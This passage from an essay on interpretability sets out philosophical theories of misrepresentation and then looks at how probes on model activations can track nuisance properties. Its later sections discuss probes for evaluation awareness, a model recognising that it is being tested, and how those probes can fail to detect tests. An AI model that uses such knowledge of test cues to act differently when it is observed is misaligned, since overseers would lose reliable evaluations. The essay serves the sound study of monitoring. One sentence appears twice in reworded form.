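If all three hold, the state means "horse" and its response to the cow at night is an error. This seems right for many ordinary confusions. A network might respond to the cow because of its horse-like outline, and more training on dark photographs could remove that response without affecting the response to horses.

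Injections fit Fodor's theory badly. Adding the direction produces the horse state by arithmetic, and it would still produce that state if retraining made horses activate a different direction. The injection's effect therefore doesn't depend on the effect of horses, so the theory gives as much reason to include injections in the state's meaning as to include horses. Fodor's defenders could reply that the experimenter chose this direction only because horses activate it, so the injection does depend on horses. That reply works for a deliberate injection, but not for a random vector that happens to lie along the same direction.

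Critics have also accused the theory of begging the question. Under the theory, cows at night would stop causing the state if horses did. The natural explanation is that the network mistakes the cows for horses, but mistakes are what the theory is meant to explain. Fodor can answer that only the dependence matters, whatever the reason for it. In a neural network, though, the dependence itself may be ill-defined, because there are many ways to change the weights so that horses no longer produce the state, and some of them might leave the response to cows at night intact.

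The theory does have one advantage over those that address only error. A question such as "Which animal wears a saddle?" might produce the horse state in a language model although there is no horse, and this isn't an error. *Robustness without asymmetry*, an article critical of Fodor, accepts his point that the disjunction problem is more than the problem of error. Setting aside bad light, faults and interference doesn't explain why the state still means "horse" when a question prompts it.

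### Selected functions in Millikan and Neander

A heart that stops still has the function of pumping blood, but fails to perform it. Teleological theories of content, also called teleosemantics, explain misrepresentation as a similar kind of failure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* says they all derive the standards for correct representation from standards of function, which these theorists regard as a matter of plain fact. On the usual account, an organ's function is the effect that explains why natural selection favoured it. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but that isn't their function because the noise didn't help any ancestor to survive.

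Ruth Millikan, who developed one of the first such theories in 1984, distinguishes the producer of a signal from its consumer. David Papineau's *Teleosemantics* applies the distinction to vervet monkeys, which climb trees when they hear a leopard alarm and look up when they hear an eagle alarm. The listener's response determines what each call means. Climbing a tree is appropriate if there is a leopard, so the first call is true when there is a leopard.

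In a network, the later layers are the consumers of the horse state. Suppose they respond to it by raising the probability of the output "horse", and this reduced errors in training when the photograph showed a horse. The state is then true when there is a horse, so it is an error when either the cow or the injection causes it. But if the later layers instead combine the state with a sign of darkness and output "horse or cow", the state may be better described as "horse or cow at night", and then only the injection produces an error.

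In Karen Neander's theory, what a state represents depends instead on its producer. Toads have perceptual states that respond to small, dark, moving objects, and toads with those states caught more flies. As Goldstein and Levinstein report, Neander holds that the states represent such objects because their function is to respond to them. So when a toad snaps at a moving scrap of cardboard, its perceptual state is correct, even though the cardboard isn't food. The horse state may similarly have the function of responding to a certain outline. If the cow in the dark field has that outline, the state is correct, and the mistake comes later, when the network outputs "horse". The injection is still an error, because the photograph of the beach contains no such outline.

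The obvious objection to Neander's theory is that it makes the contents too thin, since toads need food and not small dark things. Neander replies that biologists explain how the toad's visual system works by citing what it can detect, and it cannot detect food as such. This reply seems strong for a network's early layers, where a researcher wants to know what a component responds to. It is weaker for later layers, whose states may combine so many cues that no simple list of visible features describes them.

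Both theories depend on history, so they face a well-known objection. In a thought experiment by Donald Davidson, lightning strikes a swamp and by chance creates an exact duplicate of a person. The duplicate, known as Swampman, has no evolutionary history, so on these theories its states would represent nothing, even though it behaves exactly like the original. A file of weights that came about by chance would raise the same problem. Teleosemanticists can accept this result, even though it counts against the theory. It matters little for real networks, because their weights do have a history. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is close enough to natural selection. Training adjusts weights in the direction that reduces error instead of trying random changes, but it still gives the system a goal and a standard for normal operation.

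### Shea's task functions

Nicholas Shea's 2018 theory extends the relevant history beyond evolution. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) reports Shea's view that Swampman represents nothing definite at first, but that its states can acquire content as it learns from feedback and settles into successful patterns of behaviour.

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, describes three processes that can make a kind of behaviour persist: natural selection, a contribution to the survival of the individual system, and learning from feedback. On this account, an outcome counts as a success if outcomes of that kind helped to make the behaviour persist. A state's content is the relation to the world that explains these successes. A frog's tongue-snapping persisted because small black flying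 things were usually nutritious flies, so a frog that catches a pellet has failed.

Whether the horse state is in error on the photograph of the cow at night depends on the task the network was trained for. If training rewarded the network for naming the animal, the state helps explain why it succeeds on horses and fails on the cow, and the state is in error. If training only rewarded it for telling large animals from empty landscapes, the network succeeds on the cow, and the state may stand for a large animal. When the state is injected on the beach photograph, it is in error in both networks.

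A language model's task depends on how it was trained. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but that for a while hardly anyone hears about it. A model trained only to predict the next token still succeeds when it completes "the capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw", because people still write that. Many models also go through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers guide further training. If those people rewarded true answers, the model fails when it answers "Warsaw". The same word, and perhaps the same internal state, can therefore be correct in one model and an error in the other.

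Knowing a model's task still doesn't determine the content of its activations. A model might predict text about capitals using a state that tracks the actual capitals, or it might rely directly on which words occur together. To find out which, Williams proposes changing the activations to match real geography more closely, then changing them to match the word statistics more closely, and seeing which change helps the model more at its task. This works only where the geography and the word statistics differ, as they probably do for Australia, whose name may well occur more often with Sydney than with Canberra.

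Williams cites a 2023 experiment by Chen and colleagues that provides partial evidence. They trained probes to recover a city's latitude and longitude from the activations of two language models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. Moving the activations away from the correct location made the models much worse at naming the city's country, and moving them towards it helped slightly. Williams points out that Chen and colleagues did not test the rival explanation based on word statistics. They also scored the answers on whether they were true, although these models had learned only to predict text.

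Even a clear failure at the task may not come from a false state. *Use and usability* (2026), a comparison of how different fields use the concept of representation, describes a separate kind of error called misuse, in which the state contains the right information in a suitable form but the rest of the system doesn't use it properly. For example, a network that calls a cow a horse might have a good horse state that later layers weigh too heavily in low light.

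### What training selected for

The alignment researcher John Wentworth and the philosopher Steve Petersen brought this debate to people who study the insides of neural networks. In their dialogue *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, Wentworth imagines a network with a real horse vector that is also active for cows at night. Researchers usually look for a vector that is active if and only if horses are involved, so this one would fail their test, and they would probably conclude that it has several meanings.

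A vector with two meanings and a vector with one meaning and some errors can be active on exactly the same inputs. When they are, researchers cannot tell them apart by analysing which inputs go with which activations, however much data they collect. Landau and Keren make the same point about methods that compare patterns of activation in different models. These methods can show that two models organise their inputs in similar ways, but not why a state has one content instead of another.

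Wentworth, following Millikan, suggests asking what training optimised the vector for. If training shaped it to be active when horses are present, it represents horses even if the result is imperfect. Wentworth claims only that this approach allows for error, not that it is the right one. The approach is also more practical for networks than for animals, whose ancestors are gone. Developers who kept the training data and intermediate versions of the weights can check whether cows at night occurred in training, and whether the updates on those examples weakened the horse state.

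Readers of the dialogue raised several problems:

- **There may have been nothing to select against.** If no cow at night appeared in training, the response to such cows was never penalised. A teleosemanticist can reply that horses still explain why the state exists, and cows at night don't. The reader who raised the point proposed using future selection instead, so that a response is a malfunction if later feedback would remove it. But then whether today's reading is an error depends on whether anyone retrains the network next month.
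- **Training rewards the whole network.** A network could recognise objects perfectly well with components that each respond to an odd mixture, such as horses, cows at night, submarines and tarantula legs, as long as later layers combine them properly. None of these components need have the function of detecting horses.
- **The probe may be at fault.** If a cat feature found by an algorithm is also active for raccoons, the network's own cat detector may be fine and the algorithm may have found a slightly different direction. This would be a mismeasurement and not a misrepresentation.

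The second problem seems the most serious, because it casts doubt on the assumption that there is a horse state with a function of its own. Only evidence about how later layers use the state could support that assumption. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding also makes such use a condition of representation.

Only evidence about how later layers use the state, which the philosopher Jacqueline Harding also makes a condition of representation, could support that assumption.

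### Judging a state by its predictions

One commenter on the dialogue rejected the appeal to function, wanting to be able to call a perception wrong without first asking what evolution had favoured. The commenter argued that when a cow at night causes an observer's horse state, the state is mistaken only if it leads to bad predictions, for example about what a torch would reveal. An observer who confidently expects the torch to reveal a horse is wrong. But if the observer considers brown fur and black and white patches equally likely, the state may mean "horse or cow at night".

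A language model trained only to predict text is a good test, since prediction is both what the model does and what its training selected for. Suppose the model receives a story in which two travellers see a large animal in the dark, and the horse state occurs. In stories like this one, the word that names the animal is "horse" 60% of the time and "cow" 40% of the time. Training reduces a quantity called the loss, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the actual next word. A model that gives the two words their true frequencies has a loss of

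−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4) ≈ 0.67

If the horse state makes the model give 95% to "horse" and 5% to "cow", the loss is

−(0.6 ln 0.95 + 0.4 ln 0.05) ≈ 1.23

On the prediction view, the horse state is mistaken in the second model but not in the first, even in a story where the animal turns out to be a cow. Selection supports much the same conclusion, because if such stories were common in training, updates would have pushed the second model towards the first.

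Neither view makes the model wrong merely because the text is false. Petersen observes in the dialogue that a model that continues a text with "the earth is flat" may be predicting that text very well. The model in Williams's example also predicts well when it writes "Warsaw".

The two views differ when a state is wrong but doesn't make the prediction worse. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that tracking the world can be an efficient way to predict text, so training may select for states that track it. Williams gives the example of a model that starts from the real capital of a country and then changes its answer to imitate someone who is bad at geography. If the state for the capital were wrong, the final prediction might be just as good. The state could still be an error if training had selected it for tracking the world, but on the prediction view there would be nothing to correct.

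The same happens with weak injections. Adding the horse direction during a passage about income tax normally makes words about horses more likely and the real next word less likely, so both views count the resulting state as an error. But if the next word is almost certain, the injection may change nothing. The prediction view then doesn't count the state as an error, but the selection view still does, because the horse direction is active when the passage isn't about horses.

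The prediction view is much easier to apply, because a researcher can compare the model's predictions with and without the state and doesn't need its history. It is less suitable for finding internal mistakes before they affect the output.

### What a researcher would need to know

Each theory requires something that a table of inputs and readings does not contain:

| Theory | Cow at night | Injection | Needed beyond correlations |
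|---|---|---|---|
| Dretske, information | No false information | No information about horses | Which conditions to hold fixed |
| Dretske, function | Error if such cows were rare in training | Error | What the state indicated in training, and whether that is why it came to affect the output |
| Fodor | Error | Unclear | Which causal links would survive if others broke |
| Millikan | Error if later layers treat it as a horse | Error | How later layers use the state, and when this helped in training |
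| Neander | Possibly correct | Error | Which input features training selected the state to respond to |
| Shea | Error if the task is to name animals | Error | What the feedback rewarded, and which relation explains success |
| Prediction view | Error if predictions get worse | Error if predictions get worse | How the state changes predictions |

An observer who only wants to know whether there is a horse doesn't need the last column, because Bayes' rule doesn't depend on what the state means. In the earlier example, the observer should be 95% confident of a horse whether the state means "horse" and is wrong 5% of the time, or means "horse, cow at night or injection" and is never wrong. An observer who knows that nobody has edited the activations can leave out the 10 injections, which raises the figure to 950 out of 990, or 96%.

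Tree rings are evidence in this way. Twelve rings are good evidence that a tree lived for twelve years, although a tree may grow no ring in a very bad summer. The ring count is then lower than the tree's age, but the tree has not made a mistake.

Representation doesn't guarantee good evidence either. Suppose that monkeys gave 20 leopard alarms for every real leopard, because an unnecessary climb does little harm and missing a leopard can be fatal. On Millikan's theory, the call would still mean that there is a leopard, since that is when climbing helps, even though 95% of the calls would be false.

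What the state represents does matter when developers try to fix the false alarms. If later layers correctly treat the state as "horse or cow at night", the network is working properly, and the developers should change the probe or its label. If later layers treat the cow as a horse, the false alarm has revealed a fault in the network, and adjusting the probe not to fire on such photographs would hide that fault.

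## Which outside property a probe tracks

A probe trained to detect horses can classify every photograph correctly and still respond to other things. If most of the horses in its training photographs stood on grass, its score may also rise a little for grass. The grass in a photograph is then an external cause of part of the reading, but treating the whole reading as a measure of horses would be a mistake. Grass here is a nuisance attribute, a property distinct from the target but correlated with it.

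Accuracy does not reveal whether a probe depends on a nuisance attribute. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, shows this with two imaginary scores. Suppose a probe should detect whether a restaurant review praises the service. T is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, and N is 1 if the review praises the food and 0 if it doesn't. The two scores are

s₁ = T

s₂ = T + αN, with 0 < α < 1

With α = 0.8, s₂ is 1 or 1.8 for reviews that praise the service and 0 or 0.8 for the others. Both s₁ and s₂ rank every review that praises the service above every review that doesn't, so both have an AUROC of 1. But if a reviewer changes only the opinion of the food, s₂ changes by 0.8 while s₁ stays the same.

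With either score, a threshold of 0.9 classifies every review correctly, but the difference matters when someone uses the size of the score. Suppose half the reviews of each of two restaurants praise the service, but 90% praise the food at one and 10% at the other. On the second score, the first restaurant's service averages 0.64 higher, although the service is equally good.

A nuisance can outweigh the target without lowering the AUROC much. Suppose α is greater than 1, so N has more weight than T, and N matches T in 90% of both the positive and the negative reviews. The 90% of positive reviews that also praise the food outscore every negative review. The other 10% outscore only the negative reviews that don't praise the food, which are 90% of the negatives. The AUROC is therefore 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. On reviews where opinions of food and service are unrelated and half praise the food,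 the same probe has an AUROC of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

### Exam format and actual tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that somebody is testing it. Researchers usually train or score probes for it on benchmark questions and users' chat prompts, which differ in many ways besides purpose. Many benchmarks consist of multiple-choice questions or word problems with a fixed layout, while users mostly write free text. Devbunova used four sets of prompts to separate purpose from layout.

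The test items in exam format came from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, three standard benchmarks of knowledge, science and arithmetic. The real requests in free text were opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with chatbots. For real requests in exam format, another language model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote suitable ShareGPT messages as multiple-choice questions or word problems. For test items in free text, Devbunova used the opening lines of dialogues in MuTual, a benchmark of reasoning about conversation.

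A probe could have used length to tell the benchmark items from the chat messages, because the benchmark items had a median of 248 characters and the chat messages only 113. Devbunova therefore sorted the benchmark items into 30 length bands and drew equally many chat messages from each band, which left 1,076 prompts in each set. Some rewritten requests also contained answers that DeepSeek-V3 had filled in, and removing these made the main result stronger.

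The probes were logistic regressions on the last token's activation in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The conventional probe learned to separate test items in exam format from real requests in free text. In this training set the two properties always agreed, so the labels gave no reason to prefer purpose over format. The paired probe trained on all four sets, where format no longer gave the label away. These are the shares of prompts that each probe classified as tests:

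| Prompts | Conventional probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|
| Test items in exam format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Real requests in exam format | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Test items in free text | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Real requests in free text | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The conventional probe's answers depended almost entirely on format. Tone made no difference. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote real requests in formal academic language but left them as free text, the probe classified almost none of them as tests. These results are from layer 24, and those from the other reported layers were nearly the same.

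How strongly this weakens a positive reading depends on what share of real requests come in exam format. If half of all tests and 1% of real requests come in that format, the likelihood ratio is still 52. If 30% of real requests do, it drops to 1.7.

The missed tests are probably the more serious problem for safety work. Nguyen and colleagues applied their probe to four sets of deception tests, and it classified between 37% and 100% of the prompts in each set as tests. They took this as a sign that such tests look artificial to the model. A developer might respond by making the tests more realistic and checking the probe again. But if the probe were like Devbunova's conventional one, rewriting a test as free text would lower the reading whether or not the model still recognised the test.

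Devbunova concludes that the paired probe learned the underlying concept. The evidence for this is weaker than the 100% and 7.2% suggest:

- The first line of a MuTual dialogue is just a line of conversation. It counts as a test item only because of where it came from, and Devbunova describes it as an approximation.
- Devbunova matched lengths only for the two sets in the conventional comparison, and the MuTual lines are shorter than the other prompts.
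- The paired probe's test prompts came from the same four sets as its training prompts, so it could have learned what ShareGPT messages have in common.
- Neither probe classified any of 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench as tests. These are collections of harmful requests that researchers use to test whether models refuse, so by their purpose they are tests.

The last result seems hard to reconcile with the paired probe tracking a general concept of testing. A simpler explanation is that the probe uses whatever cues best separate three exam benchmarks and MuTual from ShareGPT.

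Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) reused these prompts in a larger study, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*. They first asked open models directly whether a prompt came from a test. The best of 32 runs had an AUROC of only 0.622. The AUROC of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model in Devbunova's experiment, fell from 0.644 on ordinary chat transcripts to 0.491 on the controlled prompts. Exam format therefore confounds the models' own answers too.

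Probes on ten Gemma models did somewhat better, with AUROCs between 0.63 and 0.75. These probes were trained on separate contrasting examples, so they couldn't have learned the quirks of the four sets. This suggests that some activations contain a modest signal beyond format. However, each AUROC is from the best of at least 25 layers, and the average over layers was between 0.46 and 0.60.

Nayan and colleagues make the stronger claim that Gemma-2-9B's representation of testing doesn't depend on format. They base this on another experiment, in which a probe on the model kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 after they altered its test prompts. But the alterations mostly added a passage before or after the original text, such as a request to answer in a particular data format. A probe that responded to the wording of the original prompts would also have kept a high AUROC.

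Format may matter less in larger models. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked small models to explain why a prompt looked like a test. Layout and artificial-looking details made up over 90% of the reasons in models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, but about 60%, still a majority, in models near 12 billion. Devbunova's result for a model with 8 billion parameters may therefore not carry over to the largest models. However, a model's stated reasons are uncertain evidence of what happens inside it.

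### Edits that change only the nuisance

Devbunova compared groups of prompts. Klein instead edited individual texts, changing the nuisance and leaving the target alone, and measured how far the reading moved. For each probe the result is

CF_N = average change in the score when only N changes ÷ average gap in score between T = 1 and T = 0

The measure is positive if changing the nuisance N moves the score towards the class that N accompanied in training. It is 0 if the change has no net effect, and 1 if the change moves the score as far as changing the target class would. For the hypothetical score T + αN, the measure equals α.

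The experiment covered four pairs of target and nuisance in two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. For each pair, Klein built 70 ordinary linear probes, which differed in layer, training method and settings. In the main condition, the nuisance matched the target in 90% of the training texts. Klein then selected the probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best probe's, within a margin of 0.01. If accuracy were a good guide to what a probe tracks, these probes should have had similar CF_N values.

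| Target | Nuisance | CF_N in Qwen | CF_N in Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of a restaurant's service | Opinion of its food | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse, from a biography | The person's gender | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Negative product review | Words such as "not" and "never" | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |
| Negative product review | Words such as "I" and "my" | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |

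For some of the most accurate service probes, rewriting only a review's comments about the food moved the "service" score 83% of the way from one class to the other. Choosing a more accurate probe did not reliably prevent this, since the rank correlation between AUROC and CF_N among competitive probes ranged from −0.61 to +0.38, depending on the setting.

A probe can pass a test of whether it responds to its target property and still respond strongly to another property. Editing the opinion of the service moved every near-best service probe by roughly the full gap between the classes, but the same probes' sensitivity to food ranged from −0.10 to 0.89.

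These results depend on whether the edits did not change the target. People wrote the restaurant edits, and a language model wrote the others. Two language models then judged each pair of texts without being told which text was edited, and Klein kept only the pairs that both approved. This left 86 of the 210 restaurant edits. Klein also made placebo edits, which replaced neutral words with synonyms. The median size of the resulting shift was only 0.01 to 0.06, so changing words does not by itself explain the large effects.

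The negation edits are the least convincing. "Doesn't work" and "fails" may differ in strength as well as in negation, and two other language models flagged 12% to 22% of the approved negation edits as changing the opinion or a fact, or breaking the text.

In the two sets of product reviews, the dependence came from the correlation in the probe's own training set, which whoever assembles that set can change. With the same 90% match in training, the typical sensitivity was 0.12 to 0.17 for first-person words and only 0.05 to 0.06 for negation. Sensitivity was lower for negation even though, in ordinary reviews, negation is much more common in negative reviews than in positive ones (64% against 30%), while first-person words are about equally common in both (66% and 68%).

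When Klein trained probes on texts where the target and nuisance properties were unrelated, the net effect stayed within 0.08 of zero in three of the four settings. For restaurant reviews in Qwen, it ranged from 0.02 to 0.28. Even this range understates the problem because shifts in opposite directions cancel in an average; the median absolute shift was 0.25. The shifts occur partly because the activations place opinions of food and service along similar directions, so a probe for one tends to respond to the other.

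Developers can reduce the dependence without writing any edits if they have labels for the nuisance. Klein's simplest method was to choose the probe that did best on texts where target and nuisance disagree, such as reviews that praise the service and criticise the food. In Qwen this lowered the chosen service probe's food sensitivity from 0.69 to 0.54 and its AUROC by 0.012. When the candidates included probes from which Klein had first removed the estimated nuisance direction, food sensitivity fell to 0.34.

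Texts where target and nuisance disagree can also reveal a failure that ordinary accuracy doesn't show. In an additional experiment, Klein trained toxicity probes on comments where toxicity usually went together with mentions of Muslims or LGBTQ people. The most accurate probes tended to score harmless comments about these groups as more toxic than toxic comments that mentioned neither group.

### How the training prompts shape a direction

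Researchers build many evaluation-awareness probes, like that of Nguyen and colleagues, by contrasting two groups of prompts that they write themselves. The difference between the groups' average activations reflects whatever distinguishes the two groups, including the researchers' choice of words.

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured how much this choice matters. Noël wrote six announcements of a test and six of ordinary use, and combined them into 36 pairs. Each pair framed the same task texts, so only the framing could make the resulting directions differ.

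Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree, with 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two directions from the same pair of framings, computed on different halves of the task texts, had a similarity of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs averaged only 0.37. Only 27% of the variation in the directions was common to all the framings. Another 40% depended on which announcement of a test was used, and 32% on which announcement of ordinary use.

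The choice also affects conclusions about whether larger models distinguish tests from ordinary use more clearly. Across four Qwen2.5 models, Noël found that the probe's score correlated positively with model size for 21 of the pairs and negatively for 15, with correlations from −0.99 to +0.94. Two published studies had reported opposite trends, and both results lie within this range.

Differences between the models explained only 0.8% of the variance in the scores. How each model responded to each framing explained much more. Adding framings therefore makes comparisons between models more reliable, but adding test questions does little. The exact figures come from four models in one family and from framings that Noël designed, so they are not estimates for probes in general. Two other model families gave different magnitudes but also showed both positive and negative trends.

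Averaging the directions from many framings would keep what they share and shrink what is peculiar to each, but what they share may not be the concept of a test. If every announcement of a test sounds formal, the averaged direction would still include formality.

### Control tasks and baselines

Researchers had standard checks on probes well before this work. The best known is the control task, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They worried that a powerful probe might learn a task by itself, in which case its success would show little about the activations.

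Their example was a probe that predicts parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label out of 45, which the word kept wherever it appeared. A probe can succeed at this only by memorising which word has which label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

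- A linear probe reached 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels, a selectivity of 26.0 points.
- A probe with an extra layer of its own reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points.

The more complex probe was slightly more accurate, but it could learn almost any labelling of words, so its accuracy was weaker evidence about ELMo. Barez and colleagues still recommend this check and write that high selectivity indicates that the activations encode the target.

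High selectivity doesn't show that a probe tracks the target property when a nuisance property is correlated with it. Suppose developers ran a control task by giving each benchmark item and chat message a random label and training a probe on these labels. The probe would be right about half the time on new prompts. Devbunova's conventional probe was right about 99% of the time on the real labels, so its selectivity, the difference between the two accuracies, would be close to 50 points even though it tracked format. Random labels are unrelated to both the target and the nuisance, so the control task measures only how much a probe can memorise.

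Baselines compare a probe with a simpler predictor, such as one that sees only each word's identity. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, pointed out a flaw in subtracting one accuracy from the other. If the activations contained information only about the rare words that the baseline gets wrong, a probe on them would do worse than the baseline overall, and the subtraction would hide what they contribute. Their alternative gives the baseline's information to both probes:

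conditional performance = Perf([B; h]) − Perf([B; 0])

Here B is the baseline's information, h is the activation, and zeros replace the activation in the second probe. The difference measures what the activation adds to B. In the language model RoBERTa, information about parts of speech seemed to fade in later layers, but Hewitt and colleagues found that the information not available from the word alone lasted much deeper into the network.

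If B contains the nuisance, conditional probing can show whether the activations help to predict the target beyond it. For example, it can check whether activations improve predictions of "test" when the probe is also given the format. But it can't show how much a particular probe's score depends on the nuisance. The hypothetical score T + αN predicts T better than N alone does, so it would pass however large α is.

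### Testing a probe against named rivals

Psychologists have long had to ask what a test measures as well as how well it predicts. A test has construct validity if it measures the property, or construct, that it is meant to measure. Discriminant validity is the requirement that a measure be distinct from measures of related properties. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) gives the example of a questionnaire for depression. Depression and anxiety often occur together, so even good questionnaires for the two will have correlated scores. But if the depression questionnaire predicts the consequences of anxiety just as well as those of depression, something is wrong with it.

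Anyone who claims that a probe measures a property should name the other properties that could produce the same readings, vary each one while holding the target property fixed, and report how much the reading changes. Klein's edits do this directly, while Devbunova's four sets do it more roughly because the prompts that differ in format also differ in other ways.

Much current work does not establish which outside property a probe tracks. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that probes separate tests from ordinary use in six models, but all the tests in its final comparison came from one honesty benchmark and all the ordinary prompts came from one collection of user conversations. Any property that usually differs between those two sources could produce the result. Measures of social concepts built from numerical representations of text have the same problem, because they often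 pick up topic and style as well. *The Proxy Presumption* (2026) recommends a standard report of validity checks for such measures and treats discriminant validity as the main check.

The requirement is harder to apply when the target is a situation. A researcher can change whether a review praises the service by editing the review, but editing a prompt doesn't change whether somebody is really running a test. The reading can respond to the situation only through cues in the text, such as exam format.

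A person would also recognise a test partly by its layout, so a probe's sensitivity to format is not a problem if the claim is only that the probe picks up cues that often accompany tests. But this sensitivity doesn't support the stronger claim that the model has concluded somebody is testing it. A model that had concluded this should do so from other cues too, so the probe's reading should stay high when a test loses its exam format but keeps other clear signs, such as an implausibly convenient opportunity to cheat. Researchers who make the stronger claim therefore have to vary the cues one at a time.

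Measures of the same property should also agree with one another, which psychologists call convergent validity. Nayan and colleagues compared six measures of evaluation awareness across their models, and only one of the 15 correlations between them was statistically significant. How well models identified tests when asked was unrelated to how well probes identified them (a correlation of −0.11). The six measures therefore can't all be tracking the same property.

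Passing every check on a list of rivals still leaves the properties that nobody listed. Suppose the score is really

s = T + αN + βM

where M is a second nuisance. Editing N measures α, and a developer who finds that α is zero has learned nothing about β. Training on texts where N is unrelated to the target doesn't help either, if M still accompanies the target in those texts. Any two collections of text differ in countless ways, so no list of rivals can be complete.

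Nguyen and colleagues' probe clearly beat prompt length, the number of special characters and random directions, and they concluded that it had learned meaningful features rather than exploiting spurious correlations. They didn't compare it with word choice. Noël later trained a classifier only on word counts from the same set of test prompts, and it separated the two classes with an AUROC of 0.993. The classifier associated words such as "choice" and "would" with tests, and "write" and "message" with ordinary use. This does not prove that the probe responded to those words, but any direction correlated with them would have scored well.

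A random direction may also have been too weak a baseline. Noël kept the prompts and method of a similar published probe but randomly swapped which prompt in each pair counted as the "test" one, so the resulting direction had no consistent meaning. For four models, the scores of these directions at the best layer were typically 70% to 116% as far from chance as the published scores.

Some rival properties are so specific to one dataset that few people would think of them. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, one direction predicted the model's marker with an AUROC of 0.931 on the benchmark BBH, but only 0.44 to 0.50 on three other sets of prompts. Every BBH prompt began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicted the marker with an AUROC of 0.973.

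Developers can also search for rival properties they haven't thought of. A word-count classifier like Noël's takes little compute, and its most heavily weighted words suggest what to vary next. Testing the probe on texts from new sources can break correlations that nobody has noticed. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), probes for harmful requests on a small Gemma model were 98.8% to 99.6% accurate on data like their training data, but recognised only 7.5% to 34.2% of the harmful requests in two other collections. A drop like this shows that something is wrong but doesn't identify the rival property. A good result is reassuring only to the extent that the new sources differ from the old ones, and new benchmarks often use the same exam format.

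## Readings that arise when the property is absent

Hardly anyone edits activations outside a laboratory, so for people who run probes on ordinary traffic, it matters more how often a network's own processing produces a reading without its usual cause. This can happen when a model follows an instruction to think of something, works out a step the text leaves out, or predicts a word that does not appear. It can also happen when the input contains nothing recognisable.

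Not all of these readings are mistakes. Suppose an "aquarium" probe gives a high score while a model writes a sentence about a painting. The score is a false alarm if the probe's label is "this sentence is about aquariums", but it may be correct if the label is "the model is processing something about aquariums".

### Instructions to think about something

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude models to write out a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". Lindsey took a direction for each word from the model's activations on a prompt about that word. The reading was the cosine similarity between the unrelated word's direction and the activation at each token of the copied sentence. Directions for other unrelated words provided a baseline.

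In every model, the reading for the chosen word was above the baseline, although the sentence was unrelated to that word. But the prompt contains the word "aquariums", so the reading could come from the instruction alone.

Lindsey therefore compared these prompts with ones that told the model *not* to think about the word. Both versions name the word, so an echo should be about equally strong in both. In every model, the reading was higher when the instruction was to think about the word. Promising a reward for thinking about it had much the same effect as a direct instruction. Lindsey also tried remarks such as "I often think about aquariums" and "I don't often think about aquariums". The difference between these was much smaller or absent, so positive phrasing alone does not explain the difference between the instructions.

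Even so, most models had a reading above the baseline when told not to think about the word. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, another study of Claude models, suggests that the echo can be large. Its method gives every word in the model's vocabulary a direction, based on how much a small move along it makes the model more likely to say that word, now or later, averaged over many texts. The researchers then checked whether the target ever became the top-ranked word while the model copied an unrelated sentence. They compared several kinds of prompt:

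- With no mention of the target, it almost never reached the top.
- With a bare mention and no instruction, it did so on most trials in two of the three tasks.
- An instruction to concentrate on the target added only a little to this.
- An instruction not to think about it left the rate about where a bare mention had put it.
- A remark that the target was irrelevant to the task brought the rate well below that.

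These results are compatible with Lindsey's, because a word can reach the top somewhere in the sentence under both instructions and still be stronger on average under one of them. But the results mean that a developer who finds a high "aquarium" reading should first check whether the word came up earlier in the conversation, since the reading would then have an ordinary external cause.

Some readings can't be explained as echoes of the input. In one example, the model copied "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while under instruction to work out 3² − 2. Halfway through the word "crookedly", the top-ranked words included "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones. Neither number appears in the sum or the sentence, so the network must have calculated them. The "seven" reading matches the answer to the sum, even though nothing in the copied sentence is about seven.

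The reading also depends on the layer. In Claude Opus 4.1, the reading for the chosen word fell back to baseline by the final layer, while in the older Claude 3 models it stayed above baseline. Lindsey suggests that the older models were partly preparing to say the word. A probe on the last layer of Opus 4.1 would not have detected the effect.

A probe can sometimes distinguish a property of the text from a topic the model has been asked to consider. In the study of word directions, the researchers showed a model JavaScript code and told it to imagine the code was Python. The reading for the word "Python" rose sharply, but the reading from a separate probe, trained to distinguish Python from other code, hardly changed. Across four such properties, with 24 texts for each, the instruction shifted the readings from this kind of probe by at most about one standard deviation, while texts that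 had the property shifted them by three to six.

This separation arises partly because the researchers had removed the part of the probe that lay along word directions, which the instruction affects most. An ordinary probe for Python code would keep that part, so an instruction to imagine Python could well raise its score. The word readings also did not reflect some properties that were present. A sentence in the past tense raised the tense probe's score by six standard deviations, but the word "past" remained far down the ranking.

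### Steps that a text leaves out

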